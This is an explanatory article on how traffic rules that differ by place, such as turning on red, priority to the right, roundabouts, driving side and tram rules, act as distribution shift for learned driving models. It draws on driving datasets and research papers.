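# Local traffic rules and learned driving models: what happens when the correct maneuver depends on the place

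## What does it mean for a traffic rule to be a distribution shift?

A learned driving model is a neural network that steers a car or predicts what other road users will do, and it is trained on examples of traffic instead of a list of instructions. Traffic laws can differ by country, state or city, so the same maneuver may be legal in one place and illegal in another. A model that drives well in one jurisdiction can therefore be wrong in the next, even if its sensors work perfectly and the street looks ordinary.

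A driver waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane wants to turn right. In right-hand traffic this is the near-side turn, the one that does not cross oncoming traffic. The road is clear, the crosswalk is empty, and no sign mentions turning. In Yonkers, New York, the driver may turn after a full stop. A short way south, in the Bronx, the driver has to wait for green. The state's signal statute, the New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signal indications*, permits the turn except in cities of a million people or more, and New York City prohibits it unless a sign allows it, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. The driver cannot tell from the view through the windshield which rule applies.

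*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) also uses turning on red to motivate a set of test questions for models that read images and text, in which the correct action for the same visual scene differs by region. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use. A change of traffic rule is an awkward kind of distribution shift, and explaining why requires some background on the models.

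### What the models do and how researchers test them

The planner is the part of a driving system that decides the vehicle's path and speed. A predictor forecasts where other road users will go. Both take in a description of the scene, either raw camera and laser data or a processed list of nearby objects and lanes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), for instance, each simulated car receives its own speed and goal, the vehicles near it, and the surrounding road edges and lanes, all measured relative to the car, but not the name of the city. The model returns a small change in position and heading ten times a second.

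Predictors usually return several likely paths for each vehicle, because a car at a junction might go either way, but a planner has to commit and so normally returns only one. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to distinguish prediction from planning.

Most of these models use imitation learning, which means they learn to copy recorded human driving. Engineers show the model a recorded scene and penalize it for departing from what the human did next. The model learns the drivers' habits, lawful or not. A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that small errors add up until the car is in a position no recorded driver was ever in.

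Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need a driver to copy. The model tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward, and the other cars on the road are copies of the same model. Wang and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. They start from an imitation-trained model and keep the new model close to it, so the result still drives somewhat like a person. Zero-shot transfer means running a model trained in one place in another place, with no further training there.

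An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded one, and the plan has no effect on the scene. A closed-loop test lets the model drive in simulation, so its early mistakes change what follows. The two tests can rank planners in opposite order. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) ran an imitation-trained planner that scored 0.90 out of 1 open-loop and 0.68 closed-loop, while a hand-written car-following rule scored 0.30 open-loop and 0.73 closed-loop. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found that extra training across several cities improved a model's open-loop results in cities it had not seen but made its closed-loop driving worse.

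The open-loop test is flawed for turns on red because a planner can lose points for a lawful choice. The law in Yonkers permits the turn but does not require it, yet the planner is marked down whenever its choice differs from the recorded driver's. Caesar and colleagues make the same complaint about merging, where going now and going in a moment are both fine, but the planner loses points if it doesn't do what the human did.

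### Two datasets and one left-hand city

Much of the public research on moving driving models between places relies on two collections of recorded driving. One of them, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, picked by hand from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. Boston supplies 55% of the annotated frames, and three Singapore districts supply the rest. Most of the data come from intersections, which makes them useful for studying right of way. The two cities were chosen partly because traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore.

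nuPlan, the dataset that Karnchanachari and colleagues describe, is far larger at 1,282 hours, and it comes with a closed-loop simulator. It covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Human drivers did all the driving, in daylight and without heavy rain. Each city has its habits: double parking in Boston, crowded casino drop-off points in Las Vegas, and in Pittsburgh a local custom about who goes first on a left turn. The simulator's score can fall to zero for a planner that drives in lanes belonging to oncoming traffic, and it also counts speeding and at-fault collisions. It has no term for running a red light.

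Singapore is the only city with left-hand traffic in either dataset, which affects how to interpret almost every result built on them. Karnchanachari and colleagues found that a model trained in Las Vegas did worst in Singapore. The driving side is the obvious possible cause, and the one they suggest. But Singapore also differs in its vegetation, buildings, vehicles and road markings, and with only one left-hand city, researchers can't vary the driving side while holding the rest constant.

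### What the model sees, and what it should do about it

If x is everything the model receives and a is the action, then P(x) is how often each kind of scene occurs, and P(a|x) is how often a competent local driver takes action a in scene x. Either can change between places.

Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. The images look different, but the correct labels stay the same. Unfamiliar trees and trucks are also covariate shift for a driving model, since a stopped truck calls for the same response whatever its shape. Training the model on more varied scenery is a sensible remedy.

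If P(a|x) changes, the same picture has a different label. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls this concept shift. The red light at the Yonkers line is an example. A model trained on a million such lights could recognize this one easily and still do the wrong thing.

Moving a model to a new place mixes both kinds of shift, so it helps to separate them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the model's extra error in the new place into three parts, using a shared pool of cases that are common in both places. One part comes from the new place having more of the cases that were already hard. Another comes from cases the model rarely or never saw in training. The third part, the one that matters for traffic rules, is the average of R_B(x) − R_A(x) over the shared pool, where R_A(x) and R_B(x) are the model's error on the same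 case x under the old place's answers and the new place's. For cars, measuring this part would mean collecting junctions that could be in either city and checking whether the model's error is higher when judged against what drivers do in the new city than against what they do in the old one.

Whether a difference in traffic rules changes P(a|x) depends on what x contains. If the planner receives a lane graph, a map of lanes with their legal directions and connections, the driving side is already in the input, and "follow the lane in its legal direction" is right in both Boston and Singapore. If the input shows only bare asphalt, the correct half of the road differs between the two cities for the same x, so P(a|x) differs too. A posted sign about turning on red also puts the rule in the input, so a model can learn to obey it anywhere. The hard case is an unmarked default, a rule that applies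 where no sign, signal or marking indicates it.

### The jurisdiction as a hidden variable

Let j stand for the jurisdiction. A model that imitates its training data perfectly, and that nobody tells where it is, ends up with a blend:

P(a|x) = Σⱼ P(j|x) · P(a|x, j)

Here P(a|x, j) is the probability that a driver in jurisdiction j takes action a in scene x, and P(j|x) is the probability that the scene is in jurisdiction j. The formula describes the output that best fits the recordings, and the network doesn't have to calculate either term separately to produce it.

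Suppose 60% of drivers facing our red light turn in jurisdiction A, while 1% turn in B, all of them illegally. The training data are 80% from A and 20% from B. If nothing in the scene indicates the jurisdiction, the model's chance of turning is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 48.2%. It therefore turns 48.2% of the time in B, where the correct rate is about zero.

Ma and colleagues list the usual cues to the country: road signs, license plates, lane markings, and the look of the vehicles. If a cue makes the model 95% sure that it is in B, the model still turns 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95% of the time, about four times the local rate. The 5% chance of being in A accounts for about three quarters of those turns, because turning is so common there. To turn at only twice the local rate, the model would have to be more than 98% sure that it is in B.

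The training mix also determines how strong a cue the model needs. If 80% of the data come from A, the model needs a cue 76 times as likely to appear in B as in A to assign B a 95% probability. The table keeps that cue fixed and changes only the mix.

| Share of training data from A (invented) | Turns on red in B, no cue | Turns on red in B, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 48.2% | 3.95% |
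| 99% | 59.4% | 34.4% |

So more data from A cannot correct the error, and it can make it much worse. When 99% of the data comes from A, the same license plates that were enough to identify the location at a lower share no longer outweigh the model's prior that it is in A.

These figures assume a model that picks actions in proportion to their probability. If a planner always takes the likeliest action, its behavior changes more abruptly as A's share of the data grows. With no cue and 80% of the data from A, it never turns on red anywhere, so it complies with the law in B without having learned B's rule. Once A's share passes about 83%, it turns on red every time in both places. Adding good recordings from A could therefore make a planner that had always waited in B stop waiting there altogether.

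Reweighting the recordings does not work either, because the correct weight for each example depends on the new place's own P(a|x), which is unknown. Training the model to ignore differences between places is risky for a car, because a network that cannot tell Boston from Singapore has lost its evidence about j. Cai and colleagues studied a method of this type on satellite images, one that forces the network's internal features to look alike in the training data and the new data. The loss from unfamiliar features shrank, but the loss from a changed link between features and labels grew, and the model did no better than an ordinary one.

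Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reach the same view from theory. They study hidden variables whose distribution differs from place to place. Their everyday example resembles traffic law in that who receives food stamps depends on household attributes, but each US state has its own eligibility rules. In one simulated regression, an ordinary model learned that the outcome falls as the input rises, even though the outcome rises with the input within every environment. Methods designed to find relationships that hold everywhere made a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics of each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a stand-in for the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

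One remedy, then, is to give the model a better cue to j. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia but withheld education, which affects employment and differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The recovery was this clean partly because they had created the gap themselves, but the mechanism carries over to driving. The missing variable caused the errors, and supplying it corrected them without any training data from the new state.

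The cue can be spread over several frames. If a car's cameras have recorded ten drivers waiting at red lights when the way was clear, that is good evidence that the car is in B. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) studies learners that must copy an expert who has information they lack, and finds that history can reveal the hidden context. But models trained only on recordings treat their own past actions as though the expert had taken them, and on several control tasks they did worse with history than without it. At our junction, a model that wrongly turns on red once may treat its own turn as evidence that it is in A, and turn again.

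The other remedy is data from B. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labeled data from the new place. In driving, the labels are what local drivers did. This assumes that recordings are the only source of knowledge about B, but a statute or a map of legal lane directions can provide some of the same information. The model also has to be able to tell recordings from B apart from the rest. If the training data is split evenly between A and B with no cue to the place, the model turns on red 30.5% of the time in both. Almost nobody should turn on red in B, while in A half of the drivers who would have turned now wait.

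## Which rules change the correct maneuver from place to place?

Three things matter about each rule that varies by place: how a car can determine the local rule, whether some cautious action is legal everywhere, and what goes wrong if the car applies the rule from home. A car can detect some rules from the geometry of the road and others from signs or markings, but it must have any unmarked default rules in advance.

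Two legal texts cover many of these rules. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, a United Nations treaty signed in Vienna in 1968, sets common rules for the countries that have joined it, which include most of Europe but not the United States. Germany's traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), is a detailed example of national law.

### Turning on red

Most US states let drivers turn right on red because of the oil crisis of the 1970s. A 1975 federal law, now in the U.S. Code's *State energy conservation plans* (reproduced on Justia), required a state's plan for saving energy to include a traffic law that lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, as far as is practical and safe. A federal regulation on FindLaw requires the traffic law to apply throughout the state, and to cover left turns instead in the Virgin Islands, a US territory where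 traffic keeps left. By 1977 the right turn was legal or about to become legal in 44 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to lift DC’s ‘right turn on red’ ban* (2026).

New York City kept its ban on turning right on red and posts signs at the exceptions. Bay News 9's *More than 300 New York City streets allow right on red* (2019) reports 336 places where a sign allows the turn, including 198 on Staten Island, 19 in the Bronx and only six in Manhattan. A driver in the Bronx therefore looks for a sign that allows the turn, while a driver across the city line in Yonkers looks for one that forbids it. If a parked truck hides the sign, a car that follows the local default makes an illegal turn in Yonkers and waits unnecessarily in the Bronx. The statute on the New York State Senate's site also distinguishes between signals, allowing the turn at a circular red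 light but forbidding it at a steady red arrow.

The island of Montréal bans right turns on red by default, as New York City does, while the Government of Québec allows them everywhere else in the province unless a sign forbids them. The province's vehicle agency, SAAQ, says signs announce the ban at the island's bridges, tunnels, ferries and airport. Visitors have to remember the rule after they pass the sign, and a car that starts its trip on the island may not pass one at all.

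In Washington, DC, it is hard to say what the rule is. The D.C. Council's *Safer Streets Amendment Act of 2022* (2022) forbids turning on red from January 1, 2025, unless a sign permits it. But under the act, the ban doesn't take effect until the city has budgeted for it, and in September 2024 the D.C. Code's *Traffic control at intersections* was still labeled "Not Funded". The D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Right Turn on Red*, current to January 2025, allow the turn except at listed places, and at some of these the ban applies only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Beaujon (2024) reported in *DC’s Kinda-Sorta Ban of Right Turns on Red Begins January 1* that the city's transportation department also held that drivers may turn where there is no sign forbidding it. About half the intersections were to have such a sign, and the department had no map of them.

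NBC Washington nevertheless reported that the ban covered every red light and that the city would not actively enforce it at every one. The funding clause makes the department's reading more convincing, at least for early 2025. The two readings conflict only at intersections with no sign forbidding the turn. The law may change again. The Washington Examiner reports that in March 2026 a US House committee voted 21 to 19 for a bill that would stop the city from banning the turn.

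A stored map of the rules can solve this problem only while it is current. In October 2026 a city board in Alexandria, Virginia, banned right turns on red across the Old Town district and at two intersections near schools, according to Belmore's *Board bans right turns on red across Old Town* (2026). Atlanta put up new "No Turn on Red" signs downtown and in midtown that summer. Some drivers ignore them, according to WSB-TV's *City hopes new 'No Turn on Red' signs will help* (2026). A model that learns by copying drivers could learn to ignore them too. Some cities publish their exceptions. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts (2014), lists every approach where a driver may not turn right on red.

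Article 38 of China's national traffic regulation, the *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法实施条例* (2017), lets vehicles turn right at a red light if they don't obstruct vehicles and pedestrians that have the right of way. The article doesn't require them to stop first, but New York State does. A model trained on lawful Chinese driving could therefore turn right on red in Yonkers, where the turn is legal, but break the law by not stopping first.

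In Germany, drivers must wait at a red light unless a small unlit sign with a green arrow hangs beside it. The sign allows them to turn right but doesn't require it. Before turning, they must stop completely at the stop line, not a few meters further on where the view is better, according to a driver-education text from the publisher Heinrich Vogel.

In the best-known international comparison, Ma and colleagues write that drivers generally may not turn right on red in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore, but may in China and the United States. They compiled their handbook of rules partly from Wikipedia. The entry for China matches the national regulation, but the entry for the United States is wrong for New York City, an exception that a rule stored by country can't represent. The comparison also mixes two maneuvers. Traffic keeps left in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore, so a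 right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the equivalent of an American or Chinese right turn is a left turn. A plain red light forbids that turn too, but Singapore allows it at junctions with a "left turn on red" sign.

Even where the turn is legal, the correct path can differ. *A better view on how our vehicles make a right* (2015), from Google's self-driving car project (now the robotaxi company Waymo), notes that drivers in California must enter the bike lane before and during a right turn, while drivers in Texas must keep it clear. A car that follows the Texas rule in California leaves a gap on its right, which a cyclist may enter just as the car turns.

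Turning on red where it is banned is more dangerous than waiting where it is allowed. A car from Yonkers that turns on red in the Bronx runs a red light, possibly while pedestrians in the crosswalk ahead have the walk signal. If a car from the Bronx waits in Yonkers, it loses perhaps half a minute and annoys the driver behind. New York State, China and Germany permit the turn but don't require it, so a car that never turns on a plain red light is legal in all of these places. A company that values simplicity could accept the delay.

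### Priority to the right

In Germany, a driver at an intersection with no lights, signs or markings must yield to a car coming from the right. The *Convention on Road Traffic* sets this default for member countries where traffic keeps right, and France, Belgium and the Netherlands also follow it.

Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who has to give way must not continue if that might force another driver to change speed or direction abruptly. German law also requires the driver to show in good time, mainly by slowing down, that they intend to wait. A planner that approaches the crossing fast and brakes at the last moment breaks the German rule, even though it avoids a collision.

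The default also has exceptions, some easy to miss. Under the code published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, cars coming off a farm or forest track lose priority. Drivers who enter the road from a driveway or a pedestrian zone, or across a lowered curb, must not endanger anyone already on it, so in practice they wait. A lowered curb can therefore determine who goes first, and a lane graph that records only where lanes meet would omit it.

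Britain has no such default. Traffic there keeps left, and the treaty lets countries that drive on the left set their own priority rules. The Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, says that nobody has priority at an unmarked crossroads and tells drivers to take great care. In the United States, many quiet crossings are all-way stops, with a stop sign on every approach. Whoever stops first goes first, and if two cars arrive together, the one on the right goes first. That rule is easier for a foreign car to detect because the signs are visible. At a US crossing with no signs, most states give priority to the car on the right only if two cars arrive at about the same time.

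In the United States, a street with no sign facing the driver often has priority, while in Germany the driver on such a street has to check for cars from the right at the next corner. German main roads have signs showing drivers that they have priority over the side streets. American main roads usually don't, because the stop signs are on the side streets and face the traffic there.

A car trained on American driving may continue past a German side street when another driver legally pulls out from the right, causing a side-on collision for which the car on the wider road is at fault. On an American main road, a car trained on German driving brakes for side streets where traffic has to wait for it, and risks being hit from behind by drivers who see no reason to slow down.

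Giving way to everybody is safe in both countries when the other car comes from the right. A car from the left has to wait under the German rule, so if the cautious car waits too, neither moves. German law lets drivers give up their priority, and sometimes requires it, but the other driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding. People usually do that with a wave or a nod, and a driverless car has no obvious way to make such a gesture.

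Turning on red is optional, so a car can wait without coordinating with other drivers. Priority works only if both drivers apply the same rule, so that one goes and the other waits. If they apply different rules, both may go or both may wait. Even when everyone follows the German rule, four cars that reach a crossing together are in a standoff because each has another on its right. One driver then has to wave another through.

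Hesitation can also be illegal. Both the treaty and the German code forbid holding up other traffic by driving slowly without good reason. They also forbid entering a junction, even on a green light, when the road ahead is so full that the driver would get stuck there. A car that pulls halfway into a crossing and then stops for everyone is worse placed than one that waits at the edge, because it blocks the cars it is yielding to.

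### Roundabouts

At most modern roundabouts, drivers entering give way to cars already circulating. In Germany, this priority depends on the signs posted there, but a model could easily learn to apply it to every circular junction.

Where traffic keeps right, cars circulate counterclockwise in a roundabout, so a driver already on the ring has the entering cars on the right. Under plain priority to the right, the entering cars go first. Germany's traffic code (Bundesministerium der Justiz) reverses this only where the entrance has both the triangular "give way" sign and, below it, the round blue roundabout sign. Without both signs, the general priority rules apply, according to a paper by the research service of Germany's parliament (Bundestag, 2019), which adds that German law has no general definition of a roundabout. A car therefore can't determine who goes first just from a map that labels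 a junction "roundabout".

Switzerland has a similar rule. Under its signal ordinance, as quoted by the broadcaster SRF, entering drivers must give way to vehicles coming from the left on the ring where the same two signs appear together.

British drivers entering a roundabout also yield to the cars already on it, but the rule there is to give way to traffic from the right. Traffic circulates clockwise, so the cars on the roundabout approach from that side. In Germany, where traffic circulates counterclockwise, the same rule would make cars on the roundabout yield to cars entering it, and the roundabout would fill up. A model that had learned the rule in words, without its geometry, would yield to the wrong cars in one of the two countries.

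France has both systems. Since the 1980s, its modern roundabouts have had signs that require entering drivers to wait. Some older circles still give priority to cars coming from the right. The most famous is the Place Charles-de-Gaulle, around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, where circulating drivers stop to let new ones in. A car that drives there as it would in Britain or the United States waits at the entrance while other drivers wait for it, which only causes a delay. The danger comes once it is on the ring, where it fails to stop for cars entering from the right, whose drivers expect it to. A model trained in Paris that treated every circle like this one would be most dangerous at the entrance to an ordinary roundabout, where it would drive straight in front of circulating cars.

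A car that gives way both at the entrance and on the ring avoids both collisions, but it also stops inside modern roundabouts for drivers who are waiting for it to pass. The cars behind it then stop too. Once the queue reaches back past an exit, drivers who want to leave can't get out, and the blockage can spread around the whole circle.

Turn signals also change meaning from place to place. At a German roundabout with the two signs, drivers must not signal as they enter and must signal as they leave. Heinrich Vogel advises them to signal their exit as early as possible, so that waiting drivers know they can go. In Britain, drivers signal left before entering if they want the first exit, and right if they want to turn right or go full circle. If a predictor were trained on German drivers who obey the rule, its data would contain few signals on the approach, and it could easily learn to treat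 a missing signal as uninformative, although in Britain it usually means that the driver is going straight ahead.

### Driving side

The *Convention on Road Traffic* requires each country to use the same driving side on all its roads, though a country may exempt roads used mainly by through traffic between two other countries where appropriate. Drivers keep right in Boston and Berlin and left in Singapore and London. A car that follows the opposite rule on a two-way street drives into oncoming traffic.

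Caution can't substitute for knowing which side of the road to drive on. A car can always wait at a red light, but once it moves, it has to be on one side or the other. Driving in the middle would obstruct traffic in both directions, and a car that stays stopped can't take anyone where they want to go.

A car can usually tell the driving side from the street. A planner with a lane graph already has this information. Without one, a car can still use painted arrows, signs that face it, parked cars and, above all, oncoming traffic. An empty country lane with no markings gives almost no clue, so the car has to rely on a default. One-way streets are also risky, because every lane goes the same way. A car with the wrong rule can drive correctly for minutes, and the mistake shows only when it turns into a two-way street. At that turn, the treaty requires the driver to enter the new road on the side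 appropriate to the direction of traffic.

Other rules reverse with the driving side. Drivers overtake on the side away from the edge of the road, which is the left in Germany and the right in Britain. At a traffic island on the center line, drivers keep right in Germany and left in Britain.

An engineer can mirror recordings of German traffic to produce left-hand traffic, and the result is nearly correct for lanes, overtaking and roundabouts, but not for priority at unmarked crossings. Germany gives priority to the right at these crossings, so the mirrored recordings would show drivers giving way to the left. Neither Britain nor Australia, where traffic keeps left, has that rule, and Australia gives priority to the right, as Germany does. Mirroring also reverses the text on signs.

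### Trams and buses

When a tram approaches an unmarked crossing from the left, a driver must wait for it in Amsterdam but has priority in Berlin. Dutch law, like the *Convention on Road Traffic*, makes an exception to priority to the right by requiring vehicles without rails to give way to vehicles on rails. German law also lists exceptions to priority to the right, but trams are not among them.

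A model trained in Germany would pull out in front of a tram in Amsterdam, though trams can't swerve and need a long distance to stop. In Berlin, a model trained in the Netherlands would wait for a tram that was waiting for it. The second mistake is plainly less serious, though it may delay a full tram.

Trams do get special treatment elsewhere in the German code. A driver traveling along the tracks has to let a tram through as far as possible. Before turning, a driver has to let trams going the same way pass, even if they come from behind, and the same applies to buses in a marked bus lane. A driver turning left may line up on the tracks only if this doesn't obstruct a tram. A planner that checks only for oncoming traffic before a left turn would miss a tram coming from behind. The rails and bus-lane markings at least show that a tram or bus may be coming, but they don't show who has to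 wait.

Melbourne uses a maneuver called the hook turn to keep right-turning cars from waiting on the tram tracks in the middle of the road. Traffic there keeps left, so a right turn crosses oncoming traffic, and in most cities that drive on the left, the driver waits near the center of the road for that traffic to clear. At a hook-turn intersection, the driver enters from the far left lane on green, stops at the left side of the junction, and completes the right turn when the lights for the cross street turn green. A sign at the intersection reads "right turn from left only".

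A foreign car that ignores the sign waits on the tracks and holds up the tram. A Melbourne car that tries a hook turn in a city that drives on the left but has no hook turns is more dangerous, because it turns right across lanes whose drivers expect it to go straight or turn left. The car has to pick a lane well before the intersection, so it can't postpone the decision by waiting, but it can avoid the turn by driving straight on and finding another route.

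Rules also differ on passing a tram that has stopped in the middle of the road, where its passengers have to cross a lane of traffic. The treaty tells drivers who want to pass on the passengers' side to slow down and stop if necessary. Germany lets them pass at walking pace if they leave enough space to keep passengers safe, but they must wait if necessary. In Melbourne, a driver has to stop level with the back of the tram and stay there while the doors are open, unless a safety zone separates passengers from the traffic. A car that follows the German rule could therefore break the law in Melbourne by driving slowly past the open doors. A car that follows the Melbourne rule in Germany would still protect passengers, but would take a few seconds longer.

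Rules about letting buses leave a stop also vary, but the difference matters less. The treaty recommends but doesn't require that countries make drivers let buses out in built-up areas. Germany requires this at marked stops, while the British Highway Code advises drivers to give way when they can do so safely. A car that always lets the bus out acts correctly in both countries, provided it doesn't brake so sharply that the car behind hits it.

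For bus lanes, the correct maneuver also depends on the time of day. In Britain a sign at the lane gives its hours, and outside those hours any driver may use the lane. Driving in it can be illegal at 8 a.m. and legal at 8 p.m., so a car has to read the sign and know the time. A car that fails to detect the sign can stay out of the lane, which is legal but slow. Turning left is harder, because the car may have to cross the lane to do so.

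Each row of the table keeps the scene roughly fixed and changes the place or, for the bus lane, the hour.

| Rule and scene | Correct action in one place | Correct action in another | How a car can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on red: circular red light, clear road, no sign | Yonkers: may turn right after a full stop | The Bronx: wait for green | Unmarked default; signs only for exceptions |
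| Priority: unmarked crossing, car from the right | Germany: let it go first | Britain: nobody has priority, so proceed with great care | Unmarked default |
| Roundabout: car about to enter a circle | Germany, with both signs: wait for circulating cars | Place Charles-de-Gaulle, Paris: enter, and circulating cars give way | Signs at the entrance; otherwise an unmarked default |
| Driving side: two-way street | Boston: keep right | Singapore: keep left | Lane directions, markings and traffic; unmarked default on a bare road |
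| Trams: unmarked crossing, tram from the left | Germany: go first | Netherlands: wait | Rails show that trams run there; priority is an unmarked default |
| Turning right across tram tracks, traffic keeps left | Melbourne, at a hook-turn intersection: start from the far left lane | Most left-hand cities: wait near the center of the road | Sign |
| Bus lane | Britain, during the posted hours: stay out | Britain, outside them: may use it | Sign and clock |

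## How does a learned model pick up a rule nobody wrote into it?

A learned model picks up traffic rules from its training and from the inputs it receives while driving. People draw the map, label the traffic lights, choose the reward and collect the recordings, and each of these steps brings some of the local law into the model.

| Route into the model | Rules it can carry | Rules it can't carry |
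|---|---|---|
| Lane graph | Driving side, one-way streets, banned turns, which lane to turn from | Who goes first where lanes cross, unless the mapmaker adds it |
| Traffic-light state | Stop on red, go on green | Whether a near-side turn on red is legal |
| Signs and markings in camera images | Any posted rule, including exceptions | Unmarked defaults |
| Movements of nearby vehicles | Driving side, the state of an unseen light, who is giving way at the moment | Anything on an empty road |
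| Reward in simulation | Any rule that an engineer can turn into a score | The local choice between conventions that work equally well, unless an engineer adds it |
| Imitation of recordings | Any regular behavior, including unmarked defaults | Which of the behaviors are legal |

Models learn unmarked defaults mainly by imitation, because no engineer has to work out the default first. Of the ways a model can learn a default, imitation also makes it hardest to tell what the model has learned.

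### Maps and traffic lights

A lane graph can encode traffic law in its connections. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. One lane connects to another only if a vehicle may legally drive from the first to the second, so a banned left turn is a missing connection. The model doesn't have to learn the ban, and a map of another city would supply that city's bans. But the Tartu map represents stop signs and yield signs by the same kind of line, so the model can't tell where the law requires a full stop.

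Predictors use the map, but they can do so without having learned to follow lanes. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023), removing road information raised the errors of two predictors, MotionCNN and MultiPath++, by 111% and 72%. *Stay on Track* (2023) tested predictors on recorded scenes with the road bent into an artificial double turn. The share of predictions that left the road rose from 0.7% to 63.9% for LaneGCN and from 1.7% to 67.1% for MultiPath++, although both had the new road in their input. For versions that measure positions along the lane and sideways from it, the share rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The altered scenes are harder than ordinary ones, but the original LaneGCN and MultiPath++ seem to have learned the shapes of the paths cars usually take more than they learned to stay in the lane.

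Traffic lights usually reach a model as a state for each lane: red, yellow, green or unknown. *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) found that giving a predictor the lights' future states made its position errors roughly 1.5 to 30 times smaller over five seconds. In *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025), light information improved accuracy by only 2.61% to 7.44%. The 2019 predictor was told in advance when the light would change, which probably explains much of the difference. Light information helped in both studies, but neither result shows what a predictor has learned about a car turning right on red.

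The recordings make that rule hard to learn. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 530,000 nine-second scenes from six US cities. A recording car's cameras capture only the lights for its own approach, and 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. Drivers also appeared to run red lights 15.7% of the time. Yan and colleagues filled in and corrected the lights partly from how the cars moved, and the apparent rate of red-light running fell to 2.9%. Part of that drop comes from the method itself, which favors light states that agree with the traffic. Still, a predictor trained on the original files would be given many examples of cars driving through lights marked red, and could learn that drivers stop at red less reliably than they do.

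Yan and colleagues ignored right-turning cars when they estimated the state of the traffic lights, because many junctions allow right turns on red. *SIND* (2022), a set of drone recordings from an intersection in China, leaves right turns out of its count of red-light violations for a similar reason. Therefore, neither the light estimates nor the violation count helps show whether a model has learned the local rule on turning right on red.

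### Signs and other cars

Cameras can show a planner any rule that a sign or marking states, but a planner can perform surprisingly well without them. In *PLOP* (2020), removing the camera hurt the planned path less than expected, even though the camera showed the planner road markings, traffic lights and signs. One possible reason is that the score averages over all driving, while a sign matters for only a few seconds of it. Another is that the planner can infer the rule from how other cars move.

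The corrected Waymo lights rely on that second idea, that a car approaching a stop line fast without braking probably has a green light. A neural network can learn the same connection, and it can also learn a bus lane's hours from whether other cars are using it. Relying on other cars fails on an empty road, and on a busy one the model may respond to the wrong vehicles. *CausalAgents* (2022) deleted vehicles that human labelers had not marked as influencing the recording car. The forecasts of several leading predictors changed anyway, and some depended on vehicles far away.

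Changing a single feature of the scene is a more direct test. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an imitation-trained planner that drove through 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and behaved correctly in all of them. Stop signs are easy to delete from a scene. To test a default rule that no sign marks, an experimenter would instead have to move the other car from the right to the left, or change the width of a road, and check whether the planner still gives way.

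### What a reward can teach

In self-play, a rule has to come from the map, the reward, or the way the simulated cars adapt to each other. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) gave simulated cars 1 point for reaching their destination and took away 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky or slow driving. They gave no reward for obeying traffic rules, but the cars still learned to use lanes and traffic lights. At a junction taken from nuScenes, the cars respected the order of arrival 85.25% of the time.

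But the cars' rules weren't always the human ones. Each car received the state of a light as a number, and the researchers had to watch the trained cars to work out which number had come to mean red, because any consistent assignment would have worked. On a simulated one-way highway, the faster cars ended up on the right, whereas German drivers overtake on the left. Self-play can produce a convention, but a reward for speed and safety doesn't specify which one local drivers use. Priority to the right is partly a convention of this kind, since a town where everyone gave way to the left could also have orderly junctions.

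In the Tartu experiment, Sisask and colleagues did not penalize crossing a yield line, because a car should stop there only if it has to let another one pass, and they had no general way to compute whether a car had yielded. They tested yielding in 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car behind a yield line on a side road. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, the reverse of the rule. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the model, the yielding changed in only one encounter, so the model seems to have made no use of the lines in these tests.

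Every car in those encounters ran the same model, which made it easier for them to coordinate. Sisask and colleagues list as one of the model's failures that it relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The Tartu map also includes junctions where priority to the right applies, but they don't report testing that rule or give a separate figure for roundabouts.

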